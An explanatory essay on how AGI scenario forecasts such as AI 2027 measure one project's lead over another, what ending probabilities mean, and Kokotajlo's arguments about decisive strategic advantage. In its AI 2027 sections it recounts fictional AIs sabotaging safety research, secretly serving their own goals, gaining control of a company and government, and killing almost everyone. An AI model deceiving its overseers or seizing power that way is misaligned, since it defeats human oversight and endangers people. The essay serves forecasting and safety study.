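# Lead sizes and odds of dominance in AGI scenario forecasts

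## What a lead and an ending's probability mean in a scenario forecast

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of the future that forecasters present as plausible or likely, often with numbers attached. Several have been written about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do, and about superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best human at all such work. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on and its AIs take over, while in the other it slows down and humans stay in control.

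The first project's lead over the second and the probability of each ending both bear on who ends up in charge in these stories. Readers often misinterpret both numbers. The same lead in months can be trivial or enormous, depending on how fast research is moving, and a number in a story may not be one its authors would bet on.

### How it differs from other forecasts

A survey collects dates or probabilities from many people. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The answers also changed substantially depending on whether the survey asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year or the year that matches a given chance. On prediction markets and forecasting sites, people stake money or reputation on an outcome, which produces a single probability. An aggregate of two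 such sites, Metaculus and Manifold, stood at 50% for AGI by 2030. A statistical model turns assumptions about inputs into a range of possible dates and their probabilities, usually by simulating many futures.

Unlike these methods, a scenario shows how one event leads to the next, and writing one forces some consistency. The AI 2027 team wrote its story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The drawback of the format is that a story follows one path. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project concedes that it would be awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability" in the middle of a narrative, so readers can't see which parts the writers are sure of.

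Many documents with "scenarios" in the title are not forecasts in this sense. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five "plausible and stretching" futures for testing policy, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly for their diversity. A gap between countries in such a document may be there to make planners think. Prescriptive scenarios depict what their authors want governments to do, so a lead in one of them is partly a recommendation.

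### Months, speeds and compute

The plainest way to state a lead (or, for the project behind, a lag) is as the calendar time between the first project reaching a capability and the second reaching it.

Another way to measure a lead is to compare research speeds, usually with the AI research progress multiplier. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define this as the number of weeks researchers would need without help from recent AIs to make the algorithmic progress they make in one week with it. The multiplier excludes gains from more computing power, which they credit with about half of current AI progress. It does include the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, which is why Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI that sped up coding about 100 times would speed up research as a whole only about 5 times.

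The multiplier also measures a project's speed relative to its own speed without AI, so the ratio of two projects' multipliers is the ratio of their speeds only if the projects would be equally fast without AI. If the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year with human researchers, it halves every 3.65 days at a multiplier of 100, but the AI Futures Project expects perhaps five to ten such halvings before progress reaches its limits.

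A third way to measure a lead is by compute, either as compute share or as effective compute. Compute share is the fraction of the world's AI-relevant computing power that one project or country can use. It measures an input, so a project can have more chips than its rival and still have the worse model. Effective compute is closer to a measure of capability. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI systems, defines the effective compute gap between an older and a newer model as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up the older model's compute to match the newer one, using the algorithms available at the older model's date and given about three months to adapt. This ratio combines the effects of more compute and better algorithms.

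AI 2027 includes all of these except effective compute. In the story's summer of 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. It has a multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25, and half of OpenBrain's compute share.

To see how the units relate, suppose Lab B reaches every capability exactly three months after Lab A, and human researchers alone would double the efficiency of the algorithms once a year.

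- With a multiplier of 1 at both labs, A is ahead by three months of ordinary research. Its algorithms are about 1.2 times as efficient as B's.
- With a multiplier of 20 at both labs, A gets through 60 months of ordinary research in those three months. It is five years ahead in the old currency, and its algorithms are 32 times as efficient.

A three-month lead means a larger gap in capabilities when progress is faster. The AI Futures Project used this reasoning to answer a critic who doubted that one company would be well ahead of the rest, arguing that even a small calendar lead becomes a big gap during very fast progress. But once the leader runs into hard limits, the follower keeps improving and closes the gap within months. A short lead matters if its holder can do something irreversible with it before then.

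"Three months behind" is also ambiguous. It may mean that B is where A was three months ago, or that B will need three months to get to where A is now. These agree only if B moves as fast as A did. If A has just done 60 months' worth of research in three months, at a multiplier of 20, and B still has that research to do at a multiplier of 10, B will need six months. B is then three months behind in the first sense and six months behind in the second.

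### A detail, a forecast and the odds of an ending

Readers can compare the dates in AI 2027's story directly with the dates forecast in its supplement. The forecasts below assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not grow after that. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply.

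| Milestone | Date in the story | Authors' median forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

The dates in the two middle columns are close. The authors' intervals, however, allow for superintelligence arriving in the next century, which a reader would not guess from the story alone.

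Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, how the story differs from the forecast. The team worked out its compute figures early and copied them into the story, where they were easy to adjust. Dates were hard to change, because a later arrival of superhuman AI would have meant rewriting much of what followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, moved his own median from 2027 to 2028 during the project, but the story kept the 2027 date. Other details are there because a story needs specifics. The authors had to give their AIs particular goals, and Lifland recalls putting "maybe 10% or 20%" on the ones they picked. So a number in a scenario may be a considered estimate, a leftover from an older one, or something the plot required, and readers can tell which only from the supplements and later statements.

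Ending odds are the probability that the authors give to a scenario's specific ending, or to outcomes of that kind. The probability of the broader kind of outcome is nearly always the more useful one. For example, in the race ending of AI 2027, misaligned AIs (AIs with goals their makers did not intend) kill almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. That exact method and year are unlikely, but the category "misaligned AIs take control" is broad enough to have a substantial probability.

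An ending's probability also depends on whether it is conditional on reaching the branch point. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the world ever reaches a branch point like the one in the story, and a 70% chance of a takeover from there, the overall chance of a takeover by that route is 28%. Either 70% or 28% could fairly be given as the probability of the ending. Including two endings doesn't imply that they are equally likely or that nothing else can happen. According to Lifland, the team included the hopeful ending because they wanted to see what success would take and feared that a single ending would look more certain than it was.

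### Why the best guess is probably wrong

The mode of a forecast is its most likely value, and the median is the value with half the probability on either side. The two differ for the arrival date of AGI because there is a limit to how early AGI can arrive, but it could arrive almost arbitrarily late.

When AI 2027 came out, its modal year was 2027, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later compared that mode with newer medians and reported a large shift to later dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected the mistake. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030 by January 2026.

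Part of the difference between mode and median comes from events that the story omits. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest, each with a 30% chance. Each probably won't happen, so a story made of likely steps includes none of them. But if the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so the story probably omits at least one disruption that will occur.

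The same arithmetic applies to the plot itself. Take a scenario with four steps: a rival steals the leading model, the government steps in, researchers find signs of sabotage by the AI, and the company carries on regardless. Give each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24.

A scenario can be the most likely path and still probably be wrong. If it has four steps, each with two possible outcomes, and the predicted outcome has a 70% chance at every step whatever came before, the whole scenario has about a 24% chance of happening. It is still the most likely of the sixteen possible paths, since the next most likely paths have about a 10% chance each. With twelve steps, the most likely path has only a 1.4% chance. A critic who calls a detailed scenario improbable and an author who calls it the most likely path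 may therefore both be right. It is more useful to debate whether the ending depends on details that could easily have gone the other way, and a lead of two months rather than ten may well be one of them.

Choosing the most likely event at every point also distorts the scenario as a whole. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chooses the more likely option never includes it, even though it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once in two years. He thinks the team probably should have included more such events. Max Harms had made a related complaint in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. He called the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and argued that surprises can slow AI down by more than they can speed it up.

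Adding detail makes a scenario less likely, but it can make the scenario seem more likely, because people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project warns that scenario writers may overestimate how likely their own stories are for this reason.

### Dominance, and who could hold it

Dominance is an outcome in which one actor can impose its will on all others. A decisive strategic advantage is technological and strategic superiority large enough to achieve dominance. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes it as the capability to "take over the world". An actor could have this capability and choose not to use it. The United States with its first atomic bombs is a common but contested example.

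The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that domination can be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction, since it may require safety from every existing or future attack. The requirements also change over time, as weapons that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 would conquer very little today.

Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, observes that much thinking about AI policy assumes a big enough lead in AI would give a decisive strategic advantage. Whether it would depends heavily on how fast AI capabilities change. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries,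 and even a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. On this view, a forecaster who expects slow progress can accept a one-year lead without expecting anyone to dominate.

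The holder could be a state, a company, a small group such as a company's leadership, or an AI system. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the broader concept of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine. It can arise by agreement, without conquest, and may contain many independent agents with their own goals.

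Several AIs bound by a deal could also fill the role. In the race ending of AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor that serves the goals of both and runs on chips designed to run nothing else. The two governments take this for a peace agreement. OpenBrain was ahead of DeepCent when it chose to keep racing, but neither OpenBrain nor the American government ends up in control.

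## Kokotajlo's scenarios and arguments before AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo published his first long AI scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it had happened and wrote a history of 2023, and so on to 2026. He wrote it for a workshop on vignettes, which are short, concrete stories of how AI might develop. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes a method in which participants write a draft, ask others how realistic it is, and revise it until few objections remain.

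Kokotajlo thought people spent too much time debating in the abstract whether one project or many would lead. He also complained that Paul Christiano's well-known stories of AI catastrophe had no dates, durations or numbers. Kokotajlo's own story includes many numbers, but none gives the size of a project's lead.

| Year | Leading AI projects | The United States, China and chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have huge models trained on text, images and video | No race between the countries yet |
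| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train | Training them uses up a significant share of the chips from Nvidia and other makers |
| 2024 | Companies refine their models instead of training much bigger ones | The two countries fight a "full-on chip battle" with export controls and tariffs. China's leaders privately bring forward the date when they expect to be able to annex Taiwan safely |
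| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts | Training that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do serious economic work | Chips are short again, despite a wave of factory building. Chatbots from China and Russia are "generally less advanced" |

Kokotajlo does not rank the four companies, give any company's or country's lead in months, put a figure on China's lag, or give odds that anyone will achieve dominance. The only gap he states in units of time is for a minor player, a religious group in the story that builds its own email, social network and news service. Its censorship and propaganda tools are "years behind" because it is short of money and engineers. He does not expect the chip battle to slow hardware progress much, partly because AI helps to design chips, which makes it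 easier for newcomers to enter the industry.

### Why the story stopped at 2026

Kokotajlo first said that he was posting the early years to get feedback that would help him write the rest. After ChatGPT's release, he explained more fully in a comment under *What 2026 looks like* that AIs took over in his unfinished draft of 2027. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write, and wanted to get the earlier years online first. He attached no probability to that ending.

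In 2021, Kokotajlo's median for advanced AI was about 2029, so this story's timeline was already faster than his median, as AI 2027's would be later. He also suspected that many readers who expected AGI to be decades away had agreed with the story without noticing how close its 2026 was to an upheaval.

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he published the story. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo was limited in what he could say publicly while he worked there. The sequel had to wait until he left in 2024.

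Alexander thinks the 2021 story held up extremely well, with some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, well before the story's chip battle. AI also mastered Diplomacy three years earlier than in the story, and the predicted flood of AI propaganda did not arrive. The AI Futures Project cites the story as part of its track record. The story is good evidence that Kokotajlo could foresee the general course of AI several years ahead, but it doesn't show whether he can forecast the gap between two projects, because it contains no such forecast.

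### How large a lead would be enough

Kokotajlo (2019) had addressed leads directly two years earlier, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He started from Christiano's view that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In such a "soft takeoff", progress is continuous and spread over many projects. People often concluded that nobody could dominate, because the leader's rivals would always be close behind and could unite against it.

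Kokotajlo argued that even in a soft takeoff, a single project or a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and he put the chance of this at 30% or more. He thought that a project with a well-behaved AI might use it to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects rather than to take over the world.

The argument begins with military history. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years before. He borrowed chess ratings to make this more precise: a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and he put the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. His other cases were:

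- **Warships.** The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 because of iron-hulled steamships, which became obsolete in their turn. By "obsolete" he meant that one new ship could beat the whole combined fleet of old ones.
- **Aircraft.** In a dogfight against planes 30 years older, only ammunition would limit the newer side.
- **Colonialism.** Small, technologically advanced nations repeatedly beat much larger empires. Any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in its way.

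If 30 years was enough during the Industrial Revolution, then 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and 0.3 years, or just under four months, when it is 100 times faster. This is how he gets his range of 0.3 to 3 years.

### How a project could get and keep such a lead

Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue that one project could get ahead without inventing faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use all the public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the biggest hoard knows the most, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total.

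Leaks and spies would give rivals some of what a project hoarded, but Kokotajlo did not expect them to become 10 to 100 times more effective, since they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. As a counterexample, Kokotajlo recalled that England had tried to ban the export of its early industrial technology, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He replied that a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project does.

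A project that hoards its best ideas also has to fund itself without selling them. Kokotajlo pointed to DeepMind, which was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year, and guessed that a leading project could survive on money from investors or a government for about five years.

In Kokotajlo's sketch of how this might happen, the leading AI companies "go quiet", and the first is a year ahead of the second. Spying, selling and leaks cut the lead to six months. By then, he wrote, six months would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, so the leader could quite possibly take over the world.

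Those figures don't follow from his premise. At 10 to 100 times the old speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years of progress, and it equals 30 years or more only if progress is at least 60 times faster. A range of 15 to 150 years would require speeds 30 to 300 times the old one. The starting lead of one year was also a guess about what is normal for technology projects. When he later asked other forum users for examples of three-year leads, they suggested Google's search engine and Xerox's computer research in the 1970s, and one warned that it is often hard to tell a project that is far ahead from one that has gone off on a tangent.

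### What critics answered

Christiano's main objection was that companies sell access to their inventions and spend the money on inventing more, so a project that sells nothing would have less money for compute and fall behind its ordinary competitors. He also doubted that AI progress depends mainly on clever people's secret insights, and gave more weight to compute, energy and data, which a project has to buy from the rest of the economy.

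Kokotajlo conceded part of this. In an economy growing that fast, whoever could afford to fund the leading project one year would be relatively poor a few years later, so the project's lead would shrink along with its relative funding. He thought a lead could last if a government taxed the booming economy and spent the money on one secretive project. Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with search.

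Others disputed the history. One commenter argued that the Germany of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910 because the older world could not have supplied what its army needed. The same commenter cited Afghanistan, where the United States suffered a political defeat despite a huge technological advantage. Kokotajlo at first insisted that Germany would have won, then conceded that he might be wrong and that he was not a historian.

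Another critic accepted the 30 years for countries but not for companies. A great power is already a sizeable part of the world, whereas a project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of it and would have to double nearly 17 times to match the rest. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico with a tiny force, but agreed that the lead required must depend on the project's size. He never worked out how much difference size makes, so the range of 0.3 to 3 years has little support when applied to a company acting alone.

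### The mistake he found himself

Kokotajlo himself found what he considered the worst flaw, which was that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in calendar time. He explained this in early 2021 in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The lead is one year. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas give the leader a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

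Whether the leader can get them depends on where its ideas come from. If every project keeps everything secret, the leader's hoard of secret ideas grows as research accelerates, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If instead 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

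A commenter asked whether the power to dominate should depend on the number of ideas rather than on time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", but measuring the lead in ideas doesn't fix the argument. If domination takes as many ideas as 30 years of progress produced at the old pace, a project that starts with a three-year lead must still increase its hoard of ideas tenfold.

He now thought that a strong automatic force worked against a decisive strategic advantage, at least when many projects share in the progress. He still believed that a 30-year lead had been enough for such an advantage in the industrial era, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years were fairly common. He also still thought the advantage was "probably" more likely with AI than in earlier technological accelerations. He did not replace his estimate of 30% or more with a new one, but he suggested that a single corporation would probably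 have enough of a lead if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. This second 30% is a share of research and is unrelated to the earlier probability.

The two sides had also moved closer together. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up, but he did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that had been taken over by its own AIs and then took over the American government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery" rather than war.

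### The first draft of AI 2027

The AI takeover in AI 2027's race ending happens in much the same way. The misaligned AI stays inside OpenBrain, where the computers are, instead of escaping. It gains influence first over the company and then over the government as both come to rely on its advice. In the AXRP interview, Eli Lifland credits Kokotajlo with pushing this idea for a long time.

Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later. Much of the text changed before publication, but the scenario kept its early assumption that a single American company is clearly ahead of the others. OpenAI seemed to be in front when Lifland and Kokotajlo started, and they used the current situation as their default. The race looked closer when they were finishing, but by then the single leader, like the dates, was hard to change.

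Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team could have predicted this. OpenAI had been ahead mostly because it started using large amounts of compute before its competitors. If the team had foreseen that compute would be spread over several companies, he says, it should have expected their models to be close too. OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals therefore partly reflects how things stood in early 2024. In a closer race, Lifland would expect a smaller gap between companies' internal models and what the public can use, and somewhat less risk of power becoming concentrated. He would also expect the companies to race each other as well as China.

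*Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes an exercise from March 2024 in which participants wrote scenarios in five stages, ending with superintelligence. They then discussed what they would expect if they had seen a given scenario come true up to a certain stage, including the odds that humanity would lose power and the odds of a good future.

### What carried over and what was new

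AI 2027 was again written one period at a time. It includes the takeover that Kokotajlo left unpublished in 2021 and keeps 2027 as the date of the decisive events. As in his 2019 work, the leading AI developer is secretive, and its best systems are well ahead of anything the public sees.

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument assumed a takeoff spread over several years and many projects, whereas in AI 2027 OpenBrain gets from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland argues that at such speeds a company two months ahead might be able to buy its competitors' chips, since the chips would be worth far more to that company than to them. Two months is less than the smallest lead Kokotajlo considered sufficient in 2019. At OpenBrain's summer 2027 multiplier of 25, that lead equals about four years of research at human speed, far short of 30. Four years of modern AI research may be worth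 more than 30 years of naval engineering, but the historical cases can't show whether it is.

AI 2027 also has a second ending, supplements that explain many of its numbers, and a Chinese competitor whose lag it quantifies. The 2021 story describes China's chatbots only as less advanced, and nobody in it steals a model. In AI 2027, China starts well behind, steals OpenBrain's model in early 2027, and is only a few months behind when OpenBrain has to decide whether to slow down.

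## AI 2027: the gap between the projects, month by month

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain stays ahead of every other company from late 2025 until the story splits into two endings in October 2027. DeepCent's lag shrinks from about six months to two, largely because China steals one of OpenBrain's models. The lag then grows to three months in the race ending and disappears for a while in the slowdown ending.

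OpenBrain's models run from Agent-0 to Agent-5, but in the slowdown ending it shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1 to Safer-4 instead. DeepCent's own models are DeepCent-1 and DeepCent-2. The table lists the gaps in order. The speeds are AI research progress multipliers, and a dash means the story gives no figure.

| Date | Leader | Follower | Lag | Speeds | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain | Other companies | 3 to 9 months | – | – |
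| Mid-2026 | OpenBrain | DeepCent | About 6 months | – | China has 12% of the world's |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain | DeepCent | – (DeepCent steals Agent-2) | OpenBrain about 3 | OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain | Other US companies | About 6 months, judging by their releases | OpenBrain 10 (in June) | – |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain | DeepCent | 2 months | 25 and 10 | 20% and 10% |
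| September 2027 | OpenBrain | DeepCent | 2 months | OpenBrain 50 | – |
| October 2027 (branch point) | OpenBrain | DeepCent | 2 months | – | – |
| **Race ending:** November 2027 | OpenBrain | DeepCent | 3 months | – | – |
| **Race ending:** early 2028 | OpenBrain | DeepCent | – (DeepCent-2 is "mildly superhuman") | – | – |
| **Slowdown ending:** November 2027 | OpenBrain | DeepCent | Narrowing | OpenBrain 20, down from 70 | OpenBrain rises from 20% to 50% |
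| **Slowdown ending:** December 2027 | Neither | Neither | None | – | OpenBrain has 5 times DeepCent's |
| **Slowdown ending:** February 2028 | OpenBrain | DeepCent | "Close behind" | 200 and 150 | OpenBrain has a "massive" advantage |

The story gives DeepCent's lag in months only five times, and never after November 2027. From then on, readers have to judge the gap from the multipliers, the compute and descriptions of what each side's AI can do.

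### From six months to a stolen model

At the start of the scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are all 3 to 9 months behind it. OpenBrain hopes to increase its lead by building AIs that are especially good at AI research. By early 2026, Agent-1 has raised OpenBrain's research multiplier to 1.5, meaning its research moves 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI help, and faster than its competitors' research.

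The race looks closer to the public than it is. Several competitors have released models that match or beat Agent-0, then OpenBrain's best public model, so OpenBrain releases Agent-1. In late 2026, others again seem to be catching up until OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much. In January 2027, it decides to keep Agent-2 secret, so anyone comparing only the models on sale would underestimate its lead.

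DeepCent's main problem in mid-2026 is a shortage of chips. China relies on smuggled chips, older chips, and domestic chips about three years behind the best. The AI Futures Project estimates in a footnote that China has the equivalent of 3 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that the story uses as its unit. That is double the total a year earlier, but only 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute.

China's government responds by pooling its companies' research under DeepCent and sending more than 80% of new chips to one heavily guarded site. This helps DeepCent use the chips it has, but its algorithms are still falling behind because OpenBrain has better AIs to help with the research. Chinese intelligence therefore plans to steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of an OpenBrain model. It expects to succeed only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security, so China's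 leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

China waits for a more capable model than Agent-1 and steals Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, while Agent-1 could double it. The thieves use insiders' credentials to copy the weights in about 25 pieces and finish in less than two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little immediate damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks.

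The story doesn't give a lag for the weeks after the theft. DeepCent has almost caught up on models because it now has OpenBrain's Agent-2, but it has half as much compute and needs about a month to get Agent-2 running efficiently on its mixture of chips.

A rough calculation shows how a gap could open up again by August. OpenBrain's multiplier is 3 around the time of the theft, 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August. If it rises steadily between those dates, OpenBrain does about 46 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research from February to the end of July. The story describes DeepCent as moving at half OpenBrain's pace, so it would do about 23 months' worth. OpenBrain reached that point around 9 June, which would put DeepCent about 1.7 months behind at the start of August. If DeepCent instead moved at 40% of OpenBrain's pace, the ratio of their August multipliers, it would be about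 2.2 months behind. The story's two-month gap is roughly what we would expect if the theft briefly closed the gap.

OpenBrain's American competitors, which didn't steal its model, release AIs in July 2027 that approach "OpenBrain's automated coder from January", which puts them at least six months behind. DeepCent is only two months behind in August, so the stolen model has moved it ahead of every American company except OpenBrain. By these two figures, the theft gained China about four months. That estimate is probably too high, since the American companies may have better models that they haven't released.

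OpenBrain's competitors ask for immediate regulation to slow it down, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. It announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheap version of Agent-3 that is far better than anything its competitors sell.

### What the two-month lead is worth

By August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI-relevant compute and China has 10%. American companies together have 70%, but the 50% outside OpenBrain is divided among separate projects, while China has concentrated its share. The story first gives DeepCent almost all of China's compute, but in a footnote the AI Futures Project puts 60% of it at DeepCent's main site and says DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere. On those figures, DeepCent has about 7.5% of the world's compute, and OpenBrain has about 2.7 times as much as DeepCent rather than twice as much.

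OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so its two-month lead equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic research:

2 × 10 = 20 months, and 2 × 25 = 50 months.

If the multiplier rises steadily over those two months, the lead is worth about 33 months of work by human researchers.

OpenBrain's lead is worth 20 to 50 months of algorithmic research at the ordinary pace, but only two months of growth in compute. Since algorithms account for only about half of ordinary AI progress, the AI Futures Project translates a multiplier of 10 on algorithmic research into overall progress about 5 times faster than normal. On the same basis, OpenBrain's lead is worth 11 to 26 months of ordinary overall progress.

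The conversion also shows what would happen if neither side sped up any further. At constant multipliers of 25 and 10, and assuming that both projects would be equally fast without AI, DeepCent needs 2.5 months to repeat one month of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. For every month that OpenBrain works, the lag grows by

25/10 − 1 = 1.5 months.

If DeepCent reached OpenBrain's August level in October, two months late, it would reach OpenBrain's September and October levels 3.5 and 5 months late, the latter in March 2028.

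The lag grows more slowly if measured by how long ago OpenBrain was at DeepCent's current level. In a month, DeepCent does 10 months of ordinary research, which took OpenBrain 0.4 months at a multiplier of 25. The lag therefore grows by 0.6 months each month, from 2 months in August to 3.2 in October and 3.8 in November.

The lead in months also depends on the overall pace of AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project, the progress it describes in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. With the same gap in research, DeepCent's two-month lag would become ten months if both projects moved five times more slowly, or about twelve days if both moved five times faster.

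### Why the gap doesn't grow before the branch point

The lag stays at two months in September and October, although it should be growing under either version of the constant-speed calculation. OpenBrain's multiplier has meanwhile risen from 25 to 50. China also expects the lag to grow, because the United States has tightened chip export restrictions and caught the last Chinese spy in OpenBrain.

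Like OpenBrain, DeepCent speeds up as its AIs improve. Its multiplier in August is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. If DeepCent keeps following OpenBrain's path two months behind, its multiplier will reach 25 in October and 50 in November. It will be slower than OpenBrain on every date, but the gap in months won't grow, just as the two cars in Kokotajlo's comparison stay three seconds apart as they accelerate.

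DeepCent probably can't keep that up with half the compute or less, because researchers need compute for experiments as well as for running their AIs. Its lag should grow, but more slowly than it would at constant speeds. In the story, the lag is two months in September and October and three in November (in the race ending), which fits that pattern, although the text doesn't explain the change.

Everyone in the story treats two months as a very short lead. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned and has been sabotaging research that might expose it. The team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a safer replacement. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but fear stopping while China continues could give China the lead "and with it, control over the future."

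After a whistleblower leaks the team's findings, the US government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. Those who want to continue argue that a slowdown would use up America's lead unless the government could sabotage DeepCent, probably by bombing its datacenters, or agree a treaty at the last minute. They consider both unlikely. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. DeepCent is two months behind in both.

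### The race ending: three months ahead, then a deal

OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. By November 2027, OpenBrain is using Agent-5 throughout the company, and DeepCent is three months behind.

Those three months represent far more research than OpenBrain's two-month lead in August. OpenBrain's research multiplier was 25 in August, and Agent-4 had raised it to about 70 by October. Even if it rose no further, three months would equal 75 to 210 months of ordinary algorithmic research, or about 6 to 17 years. The lag grew by half, but the research DeepCent would have to do to catch up roughly quadrupled. This assumes that useful discoveries don't start to run out. In September, OpenBrain was already making a year's progress every week, and AI 2027 warns that it would soon reach the limits of Agent-4's design.

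China's leader now believes that American AI could soon bring down the Chinese government, and has seen evidence that China's own AIs may be misaligned. He offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and the race continues.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if America were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might have to choose between giving up and doing something drastic, such as attacking American datacenters. At best, this danger would lead to a deal, perhaps including a joint international AI project. On this view, a three-month lead may be most dangerous before the leader can use it, because the follower can see what is coming and still has time to act.

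AI 2027 doesn't give a lag for 2028. It describes DeepCent-2 as "mildly superhuman" in early 2028, and a footnote describes Agent-4 as "somewhat superhuman" in September 2027. If the two phrases mean about the same thing, DeepCent is four to six months behind in early 2028. By mid-2028, Agent-5 is far better than the best humans in every field. AI 2027 also says that a century has passed inside the Agent-5 collective in six months, but this refers to how fast the AIs think (about 200 times human speed) and isn't a research multiplier.

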